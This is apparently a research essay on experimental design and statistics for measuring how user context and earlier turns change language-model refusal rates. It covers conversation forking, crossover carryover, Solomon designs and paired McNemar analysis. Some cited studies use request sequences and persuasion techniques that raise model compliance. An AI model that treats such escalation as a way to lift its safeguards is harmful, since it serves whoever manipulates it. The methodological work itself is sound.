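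The 14.4% is an even weaker measure of refusal, because it combines refusals with requests for clarification. A last message such as "Which one would you choose?" makes no sense alone, and the model had instructions to ask when essential information was missing. Tannenbaum also excluded dangerous requests and high-stakes medical, legal and financial ones, where refusals are most likely. Most of the 14.4% may therefore be clarifying questions.

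The model also received the conversation as quoted text inside a research instruction rather than as chat messages. A refusal study should keep the original message format, because a model may treat a quoted transcript as material to analyze rather than a conversation it is part of.

Tannenbaum's companion paper, *The Prompt Is Not the Query* (2026), proposes another arm that keeps the user's earlier messages but removes the model's replies. In a study of personalization, this copy would still contain everything the user had revealed about their job. If the model refuses equally often with and without its replies, the user's own words probably account for the effect. If not, part of what looks like personalization comes from the model's earlier text.

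### Tools, files and memory

Copying the messages is enough to copy a conversation only if it consists entirely of text. An agent may also have edited files, installed software or sent emails. According to Anthropic's documentation for building agents, a fork copies the conversation history but not the files, so changes the fork makes to files also apply to any other session in the same directory. Suppose a researcher forks a session and asks the agent to delete a log, and it does. The log is still gone after the researcher discards the fork. When the original conversation continues, the agent may notice that the log is missing, which reveals the fork's answer even though it isn't in the transcript.

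Claude Code's checkpointing feature can undo some changes, but Anthropic notes that it doesn't cover files changed by shell commands. Running each fork on its own copy of the whole working environment, such as a virtual machine, is safer, but even that can't unsend an email. If the study only needs to know whether the agent refuses, the researcher can replace the tools with simulated ones or stop the agent before its first action, though stopping it early would miss a refusal that comes later in the task.

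Forking also requires control over the transcript, which consumer apps provide only in part. ChatGPT's "Branch in new chat" option, according to BGR's *ChatGPT Just Got A Useful New Feature No Other Chatbot Can Match*, opens a new tab with the conversation up to a chosen reply, and the user can continue from there. But the branch is a separate chat, and OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* explains that regular chats can both use and create memories when Memory is on. ChatGPT could therefore save the dose question from one branch as a memory and use it in the original conversation or the next branch.

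Turning Memory off prevents this, but it also removes the stored memories, which may be the context the researcher wants to test. The researcher also cannot rely on the app to reveal a leak. ChatGPT may list the sources of personal information below a reply, but OpenAI says the list may not show every factor that shaped the reply. The API avoids these problems. To test stored memories through the API, researchers can retrieve them once, save the text, and put the same text into every copy.

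### When the user has really been refused

Because the forked design discards the first answer, it can't show what happens when a user is refused, mentions being a nurse and asks again. Studying that sequence requires leaving the refusal in the transcript and forking after it. The copy with the nurse sentence and the copy that only repeats the question then contain the same refusal, word for word.

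Researchers can also use copies to measure the effect of the refusal itself. Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, used a similar method on conversations between chatbots and simulated users with psychiatric problems. They found the first reply in each conversation that a judge model rated at least 7 out of 10 for concerning behavior, then continued the conversation twice, once with that reply and once with a safer version written by another model. The safer version made the chatbot's next reply less concerning. Over five further turns, the two branches differed by about 0.4 points, and the difference showed no clear sign of fading.

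Some of that lasting difference may have come from the simulated user's messages. These were newly written in each branch, and a calmer reply could lead to a calmer next message. Researchers can prevent this in a refusal experiment by using the same user messages in both copies.

Weilnhammer and colleagues also replaced the user's message before the concerning reply. Here they had the chatbot respond again to both the original message and the new one. They had selected the existing reply for its high score, so generating a new one guards against regression to the mean. A researcher who forks only the conversations in which a model refused likewise needs new replies to both the original and the changed version.

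The chatbot may not treat a replacement reply written by another model as its own, which is a problem with any planted text. For borderline requests, the researcher can avoid this by asking the dose question in many copies of the conversation until the chatbot has produced both a refusal and an answer, then continuing from each with the nurse sentence and the repeated question. The chatbot wrote both replies after the same history, and only the text carries over from one turn to the next. Over enough repetitions, any difference in later refusals must therefore come from the text of the two replies.

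## Order effects and what can be counterbalanced

A researcher who can't copy a conversation may have to make both requests in one chat. The standard way to handle order is then counterbalancing, which means running half the conversations in one order and half in the other so that order effects cancel in the average. Medical researchers have used this method for decades and have worked out algebraically which effects cancel, and the lasting influence of personalizing context is not among them.

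### The two-period crossover trial

In the simplest crossover trial, half of the patients receive treatment A and then treatment B, and the other half receive B and then A. Because each patient receives both, the treatments can be compared within the same patient, which removes differences between patients from the comparison. *CONSORT 2010 statement* (Dwan, Li and colleagues, 2019), a guideline for reporting crossover trials, cites reviews that found the design in 22% of randomized trials from December 2000 and 8.7% of those from December 2012.

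Let t be the effect of B compared with A. Let p be the period effect, a change between the two periods that would happen under either treatment, for example because the pollen season ends. Let a be what remains of treatment A when the researchers measure B, and b what remains of treatment B when they measure A. The average change from the first period to the second is then:

| Order | Change from first to second period |
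|---|---|
| A, then B | t + p + a |
| B, then A | −t + p + b |

Half the difference between the two changes is

[(t + p + a) − (−t + p + b)] / 2 = t + (a − b)/2

The period effect cancels because it is the same in both rows, but carryover cancels only if a equals b. *Large-Sample Confidence Intervals for the Treatment Difference in a Two-Period Crossover Trial* (Kabaila and Giri, 2008) uses the standard statistical model for these trials, in which the usual estimate is also off by half the difference between the carryovers.

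Equal carryover is unlikely when one of the treatments is a placebo, because a placebo leaves nothing behind. *Design, Analysis, and Reporting of Crossover Trials for Inclusion in a Meta-Analysis* gives the example of a drug that may still be working when the patient switches to the placebo, which makes the placebo look effective. Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, warns in its handbook that carryover usually makes a treatment's effect look smaller than it is.

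### Context that the model has already read

In a refusal experiment, A is the dose question without personalizing context and B is the dose question with it. The order A, then B is the before-and-after design. For the reverse order, the researcher opens with the nurse sentence, asks the dose question, and then has to ask it again without the sentence. But the sentence is still in the transcript, and the model reads it again before the second answer. Practically the whole effect of the context carries over, so b is about equal to t, and the estimate becomes

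t + (a − t)/2 = (t + a)/2

Even if nothing else carries over and a is zero, counterbalancing finds only half the true effect.

In the invented figures from the before-and-after design, being a nurse lowered refusals by 18 percentage points, asking later raised them by 3, and having already asked once raised them by 10.

| Order | Change in refusals, in points |
|---|---|
| No context, then nurse sentence | −18 + 3 + 10 = −5 |
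| Nurse sentence, then "no context" | +18 + 3 − 18 = +3 |

Half the difference is −4 points. Running both orders has doubled the work and moved the estimate slightly further from −18.

This calculation lets only the nurse sentence carry over in the reverse order, but in practice the first answer would carry over too. If it also adds 10 points there, the reverse change is +13, the two 10-point increases cancel, and the estimate is −9, half the true effect. So counterbalancing can remove the carryover from a first answer if that carryover is the same in both orders. That is doubtful, because fewer of the first answers are refusals when the user has already mentioned being a nurse.

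Doubling the estimate is also an unsafe correction, because it assumes that the nurse sentence influences the second answer as much as the first. If that influence weakens as the conversation grows, as a profile's effect on agreement did when a long conversation followed it, doubling overestimates the effect.

Dwan and colleagues recommend crossover trials for stable conditions and for treatments with short-lived, reversible effects, such as pain relief. They give fertility treatment as a poor fit because a woman who becomes pregnant in the first period can't go on to the second. Crossover designs are similarly ill-suited to testing the effect of a fact about the user while that fact stays in the transcript, where it can still affect later responses.

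The first answers from the two orders don't have this problem. Half come from conversations without context and half from conversations that open with the nurse sentence, so they form a separate-session experiment. A researcher who has already run both orders can analyze the first answers alone, as long as the second answers don't influence that decision.

### Testing for carryover first

That condition comes from a long argument in medical statistics. In 1965, James Grizzle suggested checking for unequal carryover before choosing the analysis. Researchers first add up each patient's results from both periods. Treatment and period effects contribute equally to the totals in both groups, so apart from chance, the average totals differ by a − b. If the difference is not statistically significant, the researchers use all the data. Otherwise, they discard the second period and compare the groups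 on the first.

In 1989, Peter Freeman showed that this two-stage procedure, which had become standard textbook advice, is misleading. One problem is that the totals still contain the differences between patients, which the crossover design was supposed to remove. This makes the test imprecise, so it often misses carryover large enough to matter.

The other problem arises when healthier patients happen to land in one group. Their totals will be better, so the test may indicate carryover where there is none. The researchers then use only the first-period data, but the healthier patients did better in that period too. As a result, researchers tend to rely on first-period data in the trials where chance has distorted them.

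In Kabaila and Giri's model, the first-period estimate and the carryover estimate have a correlation of 0.87 if patients differ from one another as much as repeated measurements of one patient do. If there is no treatment effect or carryover, and researchers test for carryover at the 10% level and for a treatment effect at the 5% level, the correlation then implies that the first-period comparison gives a false positive in about 37% of the trials that fall back on it. The false positive rate over all trials is about 8% instead of 5%.

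Real carryover makes matters worse, because intervals meant to contain the true effect 95% of the time could then do so far less often, as Freeman found. Freeman concluded that the procedure was "too potentially misleading to be of practical use". Senn, in *The controversy over the AB/BA design*, compares the test to a medical screening program, which no statistician would accept without asking how often it misses the disease and how often it raises a false alarm. Senn (2022) was still arguing against the procedure in *Viewpoint*, more than 30 years after Freeman's paper.

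There is even less reason to run the test in a refusal experiment, because the researcher already knows that the nurse sentence stays in the transcript. If the totals don't differ significantly, the most likely explanation is too few conversations.

Kabaila and Giri also asked whether a crossover trial is worthwhile when nobody knows if there is carryover. They constructed an interval that has a limited width, narrows when carryover seems to be absent, and avoids the faults of the two-stage procedure. They then compared a crossover trial using this interval with a trial that has the same total number of measurements but gives each treatment to a separate group. The trial with separate groups did better in every case they checked, up to a between-patient variance 11.6 times the within-patient variance. The crossover trial always does better if carryover is certain to be absent.

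Refusal researchers don't face this trade-off, because they can compare a request with itself in separate sessions.

### Rotating the requests

A researcher who has to stay in one conversation can at least avoid repeating a request. In half the conversations, the researcher asks about paracetamol before the sentence saying the user is a nurse and about an antihistamine after it. In the other half, the two questions are swapped, so each is asked both with and without that context. Not repeating a question prevents the model from copying its earlier answer and keeps the second question from reading as an appeal against a refusal.

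In this invented example, the model refuses the antihistamine question 20 points more often than the paracetamol question. The nurse sentence again lowers refusals by 18 points, asking a question later raises them by 3 points, and there is no carryover.

| Conversations | Refusals before the nurse sentence | Refusals after it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half | paracetamol, 30% | antihistamine, 35% | +5 |
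| Second half | antihistamine, 50% | paracetamol, 15% | −35 |

The average change is −15 points. Rotating the questions cancels the difference between them, but the average still includes the 3-point effect of asking later, because the later question comes after the nurse sentence in every conversation.

To remove the position effect, the researcher needs another set of conversations with the same rotation but a neutral message in place of the nurse sentence. In the example, refusals in these conversations would rise by 3 points, and subtracting this from −15 gives −18. The subtraction also removes carryover from the earlier question, but only if that carryover is equally strong after both messages. Rotation can't ensure this, and even unrelated refusals changed the response to the next request for most of the models in Jordan's study.

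An experiment on language suggests how much a shared conversation can affect results even when the order is randomized. Duan and colleagues had models complete sentences about people with invented names, to test whether the sound of a name influenced the choice between "he" and "she". They randomized the order of the sentences, and in the layout they describe, a conversation contains either Pelcra or Pelcrad but not both. They also ran the experiment with each sentence in its own conversation. The table shows how much more often the models used feminine pronouns for names like Pelcra than for names like Pelcrad.

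| Model | Many sentences per conversation | One sentence per conversation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 30 points | 60 points |
| Llama 2 7B | 27 points | 51 points |
| Vicuna 13B | 21 points | 29 points |

The effect was smaller in the shared conversations for all three models, and only half as large for GPT-3.5. These are old models, and the outcome isn't refusal. The instructions also differed slightly between the versions, so the conversation history may not explain the whole gap. Still, randomizing the order did not restore the effect to the size it had when the models saw a single sentence.

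A cleaner way to isolate the effect of the history is to keep the questions in the same order and vary only whether the model can read the earlier ones. *When AI Takes the Couch* (2025), a study of how models describe themselves in therapy-style interviews, did this in 200 sessions, some of which put each question in a new conversation. Dividing the average score in the sessions with separate conversations by the average score with full history gives the share of the score that remains without the history. A refusal study could do the same with the personalization effect, as long as it repeats the nurse sentence in every new conversation that should contain it.

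### Filler turns as a washout

Crossover trials commonly include a washout, a break between treatments that lets the first one wear off. *Digital N‐of‐1 trials and their application in experimental physiology* explains that researchers set the washout's length from what they know about the treatment, such as a drug's half-life. Dwan and colleagues quote a trial whose two-week washout covered at least five half-lives. After five half-lives, about 3% of a drug remains. Senn considers an adequate washout the only defense against carryover.

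In a chat, the equivalent of a washout period would be a few turns about something unrelated, such as recipes or train times, between the two requests. Changing the topic may weaken carryover, as the shuffled conversations of Simhi and colleagues suggest, but a transcript doesn't decay at a fixed rate as a drug does, so no number of turns corresponds to the two weeks.

Filler can also change refusals by itself, as the neutral questions did in Jordan's experiment, so the choice of comparison matters. The main condition in that experiment was a persuasion technique. The user first made a request the model was expected to refuse, which was to name and rank every institution of some kind and declare the ranking objectively correct. The user then asked for just one name. The table shows compliance with the smaller request and the apparent effect of the technique under two baselines.

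| Model | Asked directly | After a neutral question | After the larger request | Effect compared with asking directly | Effect compared with neutral question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 29.3% | 10.8% | 65.8% | +36.5 | +55.0 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | 0.3% | 13.8% | −16.0 | +13.5 |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 58.8% | 41.0% | 43.3% | −15.5 | +2.3 |

On Haiku 4.5, the technique backfires compared with asking directly but works compared with asking after a neutral question. Jordan calculates that the neutral baseline would reverse the conclusion on five of the nine models, and so uses direct requests as the baseline.

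Earlier cooperation by the model can lower compliance too. In *Same Request, Different Boundary*, Yang, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on cybersecurity questions from a public forum. In one condition, the conversation moved from an explanation of the task to its feasibility and a limited demonstration before the user asked for another version. Across 75 questions, compliance was 57.2% in this condition, compared with 74.2% when the user asked directly. Even for harmless questions, it fell from 199 of 200 cases to 180. The dialogue was not a washout, because it was about the task itself and changed the format of the request, but the result is another reason not to assume that a friendly lead-up is neutral.

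If a personalization study uses filler, the same filler has to appear in the conversations with and without the nurse sentence. The filler's own effect then largely cancels, unless it changes how much the nurse sentence matters. Matching the filler does not remove any remaining influence of the first answer.

### Switching a memory feature on and off

Stored memories and custom instructions are easier to remove than a sentence the user typed, because the researcher can switch them off and alternate sessions with the feature on and off. Each session starts with an empty history, so the context does not carry over into the next one and b is close to zero.

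Alternating between having the feature on and off helps protect against gradual changes to the model, but the order matters. Suppose a provider's updates make refusals one percentage point more common every day. If the feature is on for days 1 and 3 and off for days 2 and 4, the "off" sessions come one day later on average, which adds a point to their refusal rate. If the order is on, off, off, on, both conditions have the same average date, so a steady trend cancels out. The effect of a sudden change in the middle of day 2 would not cancel out, so several short cycles are better than one long one.

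Alternating still leaves the problems that memory causes for copied conversations. Memory can carry the dose question from one session into later ones, and switching memory off removes the whole profile. To measure the effect of the nurse's job alone, the researcher needs two profiles that differ only in that entry.

A researcher can also add or remove the personal detail within a conversation by editing ChatGPT's custom instructions. This allows a real reverse order, in which the researcher asks with "nurse" in the settings, deletes it, and asks again. But the first answer stays in the transcript, so if it began with "As a nurse, you'll know", the job is still in the model's input. Carryover from the context can therefore range from nothing to the full effect, depending on what the first answer reveals.

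### Telling the model that the user has changed

When the context is part of the conversation, a researcher could try to cancel it by announcing a new user, for example "My sister, the nurse, has logged off. This is her brother." The earlier statement that the user is a nurse stays in the transcript but no longer describes the person asking.

A 2025 forum post, *Do LLMs Change Their Minds About Their Users… and Know It?*, tested whether a model keeps up with such changes. It used probes, which are simple classifiers, to estimate the user's age group from the internal activations of Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model. There were four possible age groups. Another model wrote 96 conversations in which the user's age group changed after two messages. In 48 of them, the user announced the change. In one, a child says it is bedtime, and his mother takes over the computer and asks about dinosaur activities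 for a six-year-old. In the other 48, the new user started writing without announcing the change.

The probe switched to the new age group almost at once after an announcement, but without one it took up to two turns on average, depending on the new user's age group. These results are encouraging for a reversal, but the test stopped as soon as the new group became the most probable one, when the old group may still have had some influence.

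More importantly, the probe doesn't measure the model's behavior. When asked directly for the user's age group, the same model answered "child" for most users of every age, even though its activations contained the right information. So even if a model's activations encode that the nurse has left, it could still answer as if she were there, or it could refuse because a stranger is now using her account.

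The announcement also adds information by mentioning a shared account and a relative, and it may look like an attempt to get around a refusal. To balance this, conversations in the other order need a similar announcement that the brother is leaving and the nurse is taking over. Even then, the first answer and some unknown part of the first user's influence remain in both orders.

### The Solomon four-group design

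The methods described so far try to keep the first asking from biasing the second. A design Richard Solomon proposed in 1949 instead measures the effect of the first asking. It randomly assigns participants to receive the treatment or not and, within each group, to take a test beforehand or not. Everyone takes the test at the end.

For the dose question, this gives four kinds of conversation. The refusal rates are invented.

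| Conversation | Refusals of the last request |
|---|---|
| neutral turn → request | 60% |
| nurse sentence → request | 50% |
| request → neutral turn → request | 68% |
| request → nurse sentence → request | 65% |

In the two groups that ask twice, the model refused 60% of the first requests.

A before-and-after experiment uses only the last row. Refusals rise from 60% to 65%, so the researcher would report that models are 5 points stricter with nurses. Adding the third row as a control reverses the sign of the estimated effect. Refusals rise by 8 points when the user only repeats the question after a neutral turn, so the nurse sentence lowers them by 3 points (65 − 68). It lowers them by 10 points (50 − 60) for users who haven't asked before.

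The first request therefore shifts the effect of the nurse sentence by +7 points, from −10 to −3, which statisticians call an interaction. Both figures are correct, but −10 applies to a nurse who mentions her job and then asks, and −3 applies to one who asks, mentions her job and asks again.

A crossover trial can't isolate the influence of the first asking because, as Dwan and colleagues note, data from the two orders can't distinguish carryover from a treatment effect that changes between periods. The Solomon design can measure this influence because it varies the first asking independently of the context.

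It can also show whether the neutral turn itself affects refusal. In the example, the model refuses 60% of requests both after a neutral turn and at the start of a conversation, so the turn has no effect. Given Jordan's results, a real experiment might well find a difference. The first askings already provide the data for this comparison.

The interaction combines four uncertain rates, so estimating it takes many conversations. With 200 independent conversations in each group, the standard error of the 7-point shift is 6.8 points, so the experiment could easily miss it. An 80% chance of detecting the shift at the usual 5% level requires about 1,500 conversations per group. Detecting the 10-point effect among users who ask once takes about 380 conversations in each of two groups. Researchers who only care about those users can leave out the groups that ask twice.

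Evidence from people gives little indication of how large such interactions usually are. *Can Research Assessments Themselves Cause Bias in Behaviour Change Trials?* (McCambridge, Butor-Bhavsar and colleagues, 2011) found only ten suitable Solomon studies outside the laboratory, and few signs of an interaction. The clearest case was a Norwegian study of students trained to teach their peers about sex. Among students who had filled in a questionnaire beforehand, 70% of trained students and 51% of untrained students had used a condom the last time they had sex, so the training appeared to raise condom use by 19 percentage points. Among students who had not filled in the questionnaire, the figures were 43% and 52%, an apparent drop of 9 points. One of these groups had only 49 students, and the interaction was no longer significant after a year.

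In a study of cancer screening among Cherokee women, the raw figures showed that two home visits raised attendance by 6 points among women who had been interviewed beforehand and by 13 points among those who hadn't, but the reported test for an interaction was not significant. McCambridge and colleagues concluded that there were too few good studies to tell whether initial assessments bias trials. Chat experiments avoid one weakness of this research because no conversations are lost before the final measurement.

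A limited search found no study of personalization and refusal that ran all four groups or used both the before-and-after and separate-session designs on the same requests. It is therefore unknown how much the two designs' results differ in practice.

Yang and colleagues come closest, because their groups differ in whether the request has come up before but not in what the model knows about the user. They sent eight models 50 cybersecurity questions of unclear intent, either directly or after a history they had written in which the assistant had already accepted or refused the same question. Compliance was 75.3% for direct questions, 81.0% after an acceptance and 57.8% after a refusal.

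A smaller test with 20 questions included conversations in which the model had already accepted an unrelated task. Compliance was 42% after a refusal, 68% after the unrelated acceptance and 77% after an acceptance of the same question. Most of the gap between refusal and acceptance therefore remained when the accepted task was unrelated to the question. Adding a nurse sentence or a neutral turn to these conversations would bring the experiment close to a Solomon design.

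That design can also miss the effect of the first answer, as we can calculate from the main figures. Suppose real first answers have the same average effects as the planted ones. About 75% of them would be acceptances and 25% refusals, so compliance the second time would be 0.75 × 81.0 + 0.25 × 57.8, or about 75%, the same as for direct questions. Averaged over all conversations, the first asking would seem to have no effect, even though the first answer shifts later compliance by 23 points. To detect this shift, a researcher has to vary the first answer as well, by planting it or by continuing from copies of the conversation that contain different replies.

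## What pairing gains statistically

The figure of about 380 conversations per group assumes that the two groups are independent. If the researcher sends the same requests in both conditions, fewer than half as many conversations are enough, because the differences between requests largely cancel out.

Suppose a researcher sends 200 requests without the nurse sentence and the same 200 with it, each in its own session, and the model refuses 60% of them without the sentence and 50% with it.

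| | Refused with the sentence | Answered with the sentence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused without it | 88 | 32 | 120 |
| Answered without it | 12 | 68 | 80 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 200 |

The 156 requests with the same outcome in both conditions cancel when we subtract one refusal rate from the other, so the difference comes entirely from the 44 discordant pairs. Let b be the share of all 200 requests that the model refused only without the sentence (0.16) and c the share that it refused only with the sentence (0.06). The refusal rate is lower with the sentence by b − c, or 10 percentage points.

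### The variance of a paired difference

Each refusal rate has a standard error, the typical size of its chance error. For a rate p measured on n requests, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), which gives s₁ = 3.46 points for the 60% rate and s₂ = 3.54 points for the 50% rate. If the two rates came from unrelated sets of requests, their variances (the squares of the standard errors) would add, and the difference would have a standard error of 4.9 points.

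With the same requests in both conditions, the variance of the difference is

s₁² + s₂² − 2r·s₁·s₂

where r is the correlation between the two outcomes across requests. If the set happens to contain many requests that the model tends to refuse, both rates come out too high, and the subtraction removes the error they share. Here r is about 0.57, so the variance is 12.0 + 12.5 − 14.0 = 10.5 squared points, and the standard error is 3.2 points.

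For yes-or-no outcomes, the discordant pairs alone give the same result. Score a request as 1 if the model refused it only without the sentence, −1 if it refused it only with the sentence, and 0 if the outcome didn't change. The average score is b − c. The average squared score is b + c, because 1 and −1 both have a square of 1. A variance is the average square minus the square of the average, so the variance of the estimated difference is

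(b + c − (b − c)²) / n

In the example, this is (0.22 − 0.01)/200 = 0.00105, and its square root, the standard error, is again 3.2 points. The 95% interval for the drop in refusals runs from 3.6 to 16.4 points, compared with 0.3 to 19.7 points if the researcher ignores the pairing.

Statisticians have long known this. The advice reached model evaluation mainly through Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), which calls the gain "free" because it requires no additional answers. Miller also asks researchers to publish the correlation between the scores they compare. The formulas assume independent requests and correct scoring, so near-duplicate requests and judge errors add uncertainty. Kaplan's *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) accounts for both.

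### McNemar's test

If the nurse sentence made no difference, each of the 44 discordant pairs would be equally likely to go either way. The p-value of the exact McNemar test, which Yildirim used for the agents with biographies, is therefore the probability that 44 fair coin tosses split 32 to 12 or more unevenly:

p = 2 × [C(44, 0) + C(44, 1) + … + C(44, 12)] / 2⁴⁴ = 0.004

Here C(44, j) is the number of ways to choose j tosses out of 44. With many discordant pairs, a simpler approximation is to divide the squared difference between the two counts by their sum. This gives (32 − 12)²/44 = 9.1, which corresponds to a p-value of 0.003. A test that treats the two sets of answers as unrelated gives about 0.04 for the same data.

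The approximation amounts to dividing the difference by its standard error, but with (b + c)/n as the variance. The (b − c)² term disappears because the test assumes no effect. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) shows that this test, the variance formula and the bootstrap (drawing many new samples from the existing requests) agree closely unless the difference is large.

The exact and approximate tests can disagree near the significance threshold. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) reports a comparison of two models in which the approximate test gave a p-value of 0.049 and the exact test gave 0.054. The exact test is somewhat conservative. In simulations that should have detected a difference 80% of the time, the exact test typically detected it 76% of the time and the approximate test 79%.

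McNemar's test uses only the requests whose outcomes changed, so its p-value doesn't measure the size of the effect. A split of 32 to 12 gives the same p-value for 200 requests as for 2,000, but refusals drop by 10 percentage points with 200 requests and by 1 point with 2,000. The difference and its confidence interval should therefore be reported with the p-value.

### How many requests are enough

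To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the 5% level, the researcher needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / (difference)²

requests. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. V is the variance contributed by one request in each condition, which is 0.21 for the paired experiment and 0.24 + 0.25 = 0.49 for unrelated sets of requests.

For a 10-point difference, the formula gives about 165 requests for the paired experiment and 385 per arm for the unpaired one. The paired experiment needs 330 answers in total and the unpaired one 770. The researcher also writes or collects 165 requests instead of 770, which may matter more if good requests are scarce.

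The figure of 165 requests depends on the share of discordant pairs, which the researcher doesn't know beforehand. Detecting a 10-point drop takes only about 86 requests if b = 0.11 and c = 0.01, but about 306 if b = 0.25 and c = 0.15. A pilot run can estimate this share. Without a pilot, the researcher can use Wang's rule of thumb for comparing two models, that V is usually close to p(1 − p), the variance of a single model's score. In the example this is 0.24, which gives about 188 requests. The rule comes from tests of correct answers, so for refusal it is only a starting point.

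Kotawala describes a mistake that halves the planned sample size. To account for pairing, a researcher might multiply the result of a calculator for unpaired experiments by 1 − r. This works only if the calculator counted the variance of both arms, and not all calculators do. In the example, one arm has a variance of about 0.245, and multiplying it by 1 − r = 0.43 gives 0.105, half the correct 0.21. The researcher would then plan for about 83 requests and have roughly a 51% chance of detecting the effect instead of 80%. Calculating V directly from b and c avoids the problem.

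Miller also seems to have made an arithmetic error in a worked example. Two models' scores each have a variance of 1/12, and their correlation is 0.5. Miller says that pairing reduces the variance of their difference by a third, from 1/6 to 1/9, but the paper's formula gives 1/6 − 2 × 1/24 = 1/12, a reduction of one half. Detecting a 3-point difference would then take about 727 questions rather than the 969 in the paper.

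### The same requests, not the same conversation

None of this requires both answers to come from one conversation. Let p_i be the probability that the model refuses request i without the nurse sentence, and q_i the probability that it refuses with it. The correlation r depends on the covariance of the two outcomes, which is the sum of two parts:

covariance of p_i and q_i across requests + average covariance of the two answers to one request

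In separate sessions, the model samples each answer without having seen the other, so the second term is zero. The first term remains, because if the model tends to refuse a request from a stranger, it usually tends to refuse it from a nurse too. This term is also the whole gain in Miller's formula. A forked design has the same advantage, since both copies of the conversation end with the same request.

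The 200 requests could consist of 40 that the model always refuses, 60 that it never refuses, and 100 borderline ones that it refuses 80% of the time without the nurse sentence and 60% of the time with it. On average, separate sessions would then produce the counts in the table. Of the 100 borderline requests, 0.8 × 0.4 × 100 = 32 are refused without the sentence and answered with it, and 0.2 × 0.6 × 100 = 12 are answered without it and refused with it. The correlation is 0.57 even though no answer influenced another.

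In this example, the sentence doesn't make a refusal more likely for any of the requests, so all 12 reversed cases are due to chance. A researcher who reads through them to find out why the model is stricter with nurses would be trying to explain random variation.

A before-and-after experiment also uses the same requests, so it has the same covariance across requests. Only carryover can add more covariance, and any carryover that improves precision also changes the effect the researcher wants to measure.

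### When the second answer repeats the first

To illustrate this drawback, suppose the researcher runs the same 200 requests in a before-and-after design. In 30% of the conversations, the model repeats its first decision, and in the other 70% it decides as it would in a fresh session. This example simplifies carryover, whose measured effects on commercial models varied in both size and direction.

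Repeating a decision turns a discordant pair into one with no change. The share b falls from 0.16 to 0.7 × 0.16 = 0.112, and c falls from 0.06 to 0.042. The estimated drop in refusals is then 7 points, which is 3 points below the correct value of 10. The variance is (0.154 − 0.0049)/200 = 0.00075, so the standard error shrinks from 3.2 to 2.7 points and the wrong estimate looks more precise. The correlation also rises from 0.57 to 0.70, which would normally be a sign that pairing is working well.

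Researchers can't see this problem in the data, because a repeated refusal looks just like a fresh one. The standard error is smaller, but the estimate has shrunk proportionally more, so the experiment is worse at detecting an effect and now needs about 239 requests instead of 165 to reach 80% power.

Mean squared error combines both kinds of error. It is the variance plus the square of the bias, here 0.03² = 0.0009.

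| Design | 200 requests per condition | 2,000 requests per condition |
|---|---|---|
| Separate sessions, different requests in each condition | 0.00245 | 0.000245 |
| Separate sessions, same requests | 0.00105 | 0.000105 |
| Before-and-after, 30% repeated decisions | 0.00165 | 0.00097 |

With ten times as many requests, the error of the separate-session designs falls to a tenth. The error of the before-and-after design falls by only about 40%, because nearly all of what remains is bias. The 95% interval from the before-and-after design contains the true value of 10 points in about 80% of experiments with 200 requests, but in only about 7% of those with 2,000, because the larger sample narrows the interval around a biased estimate.

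The top and bottom rows show the trade-off that Greenwald described for experiments on people. With 200 requests, the before-and-after design still does better than using different requests in each condition, but it falls behind at about 380 requests. The design in the middle row avoids this trade-off.

The exception is an experiment with fewer than about 68 requests, where the before-and-after design has a slightly smaller mean squared error than even separate sessions with the same requests. Carryover that pulls every estimate toward zero also reduces the variance, and in a very small experiment that reduction outweighs the bias. This is a poor reason to choose the design, because the researcher doesn't know how large the bias is, and carryover could instead push the estimate away from zero.

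### Repeated answers to the same request

As with Yildirim's agents, one answer per condition can't show which discordant pairs are due to chance. The counts in the example could come from the 100 borderline requests described above, or from a model that always gives the same outcome for the same prompt, where adding the nurse sentence turns 32 refusals into answers and 12 answers into refusals. Repeating each request several times per condition would distinguish the two cases.

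Wang calls the two sources of error prediction noise and data noise. Prediction noise is the variation between answers to the same question, and data noise comes from having drawn these particular questions and not others. With K answers per request in each condition, the variance of the paired difference is

[variance of d_i + (average of p_i(1 − p_i) + average of q_i(1 − q_i)) / K] / n

where d_i is again the effect of the context on request i. Only the prediction noise shrinks as K grows. For the borderline requests, the variance of d_i is 0.01 and the prediction noise is 0.08 + 0.12 = 0.20, so repetition helps a great deal. If every change is stable, the variance of d_i is 0.21 and there is no prediction noise to remove. The table shows the standard errors in percentage points for 200 requests.

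| Answers per request in each condition | Borderline requests, unpaired | Borderline requests, paired | Stable changes, paired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 4.4 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 4.1 | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 3.9 | 1.2 | 3.2 |
| No limit | 3.8 | 0.7 | 3.2 |

Repeating each request does little to make the unpaired comparison more precise, even when most changes are due to chance, because the differences between requests remain. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, give this as the reason repeated answers still need pairing. They compared versions of a model on 200 prompts, averaging each version's eight answers to a prompt and subtracting the averages prompt by prompt. To calculate the uncertainty, they resampled whole prompts, keeping each prompt's answers together. One training method lowered the rate of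 unsafe responses by 5.5 points, with an interval from 3.5 to 7.6.

Wang's figures for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, follow the same pattern. For two typical models that solve about half the problems, the standard error of the difference is about 6 points without pairing or averaging, 4 points with either one, and 1 to 2 points with both. Across many tests, prediction noise in paired comparisons was usually larger than data noise. These tests all measured whether answers were correct, and refusals may be more stable.

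Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured this stability for four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model received 876 harmful requests, each repeated with five random seeds, at several temperatures (higher temperatures make the sampling more random). At temperature 1, between 13% and 24% of the requests got more than one label (refusal, partial answer or full answer) across the five seeds. Labels varied especially often for requests for copyrighted text and hardly at all for the 15 requests about self-harm.

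Repetition is therefore most useful for a minority of requests. A pilot run can identify them, but the final estimate should exclude the pilot answers to avoid bias from regression to the mean.

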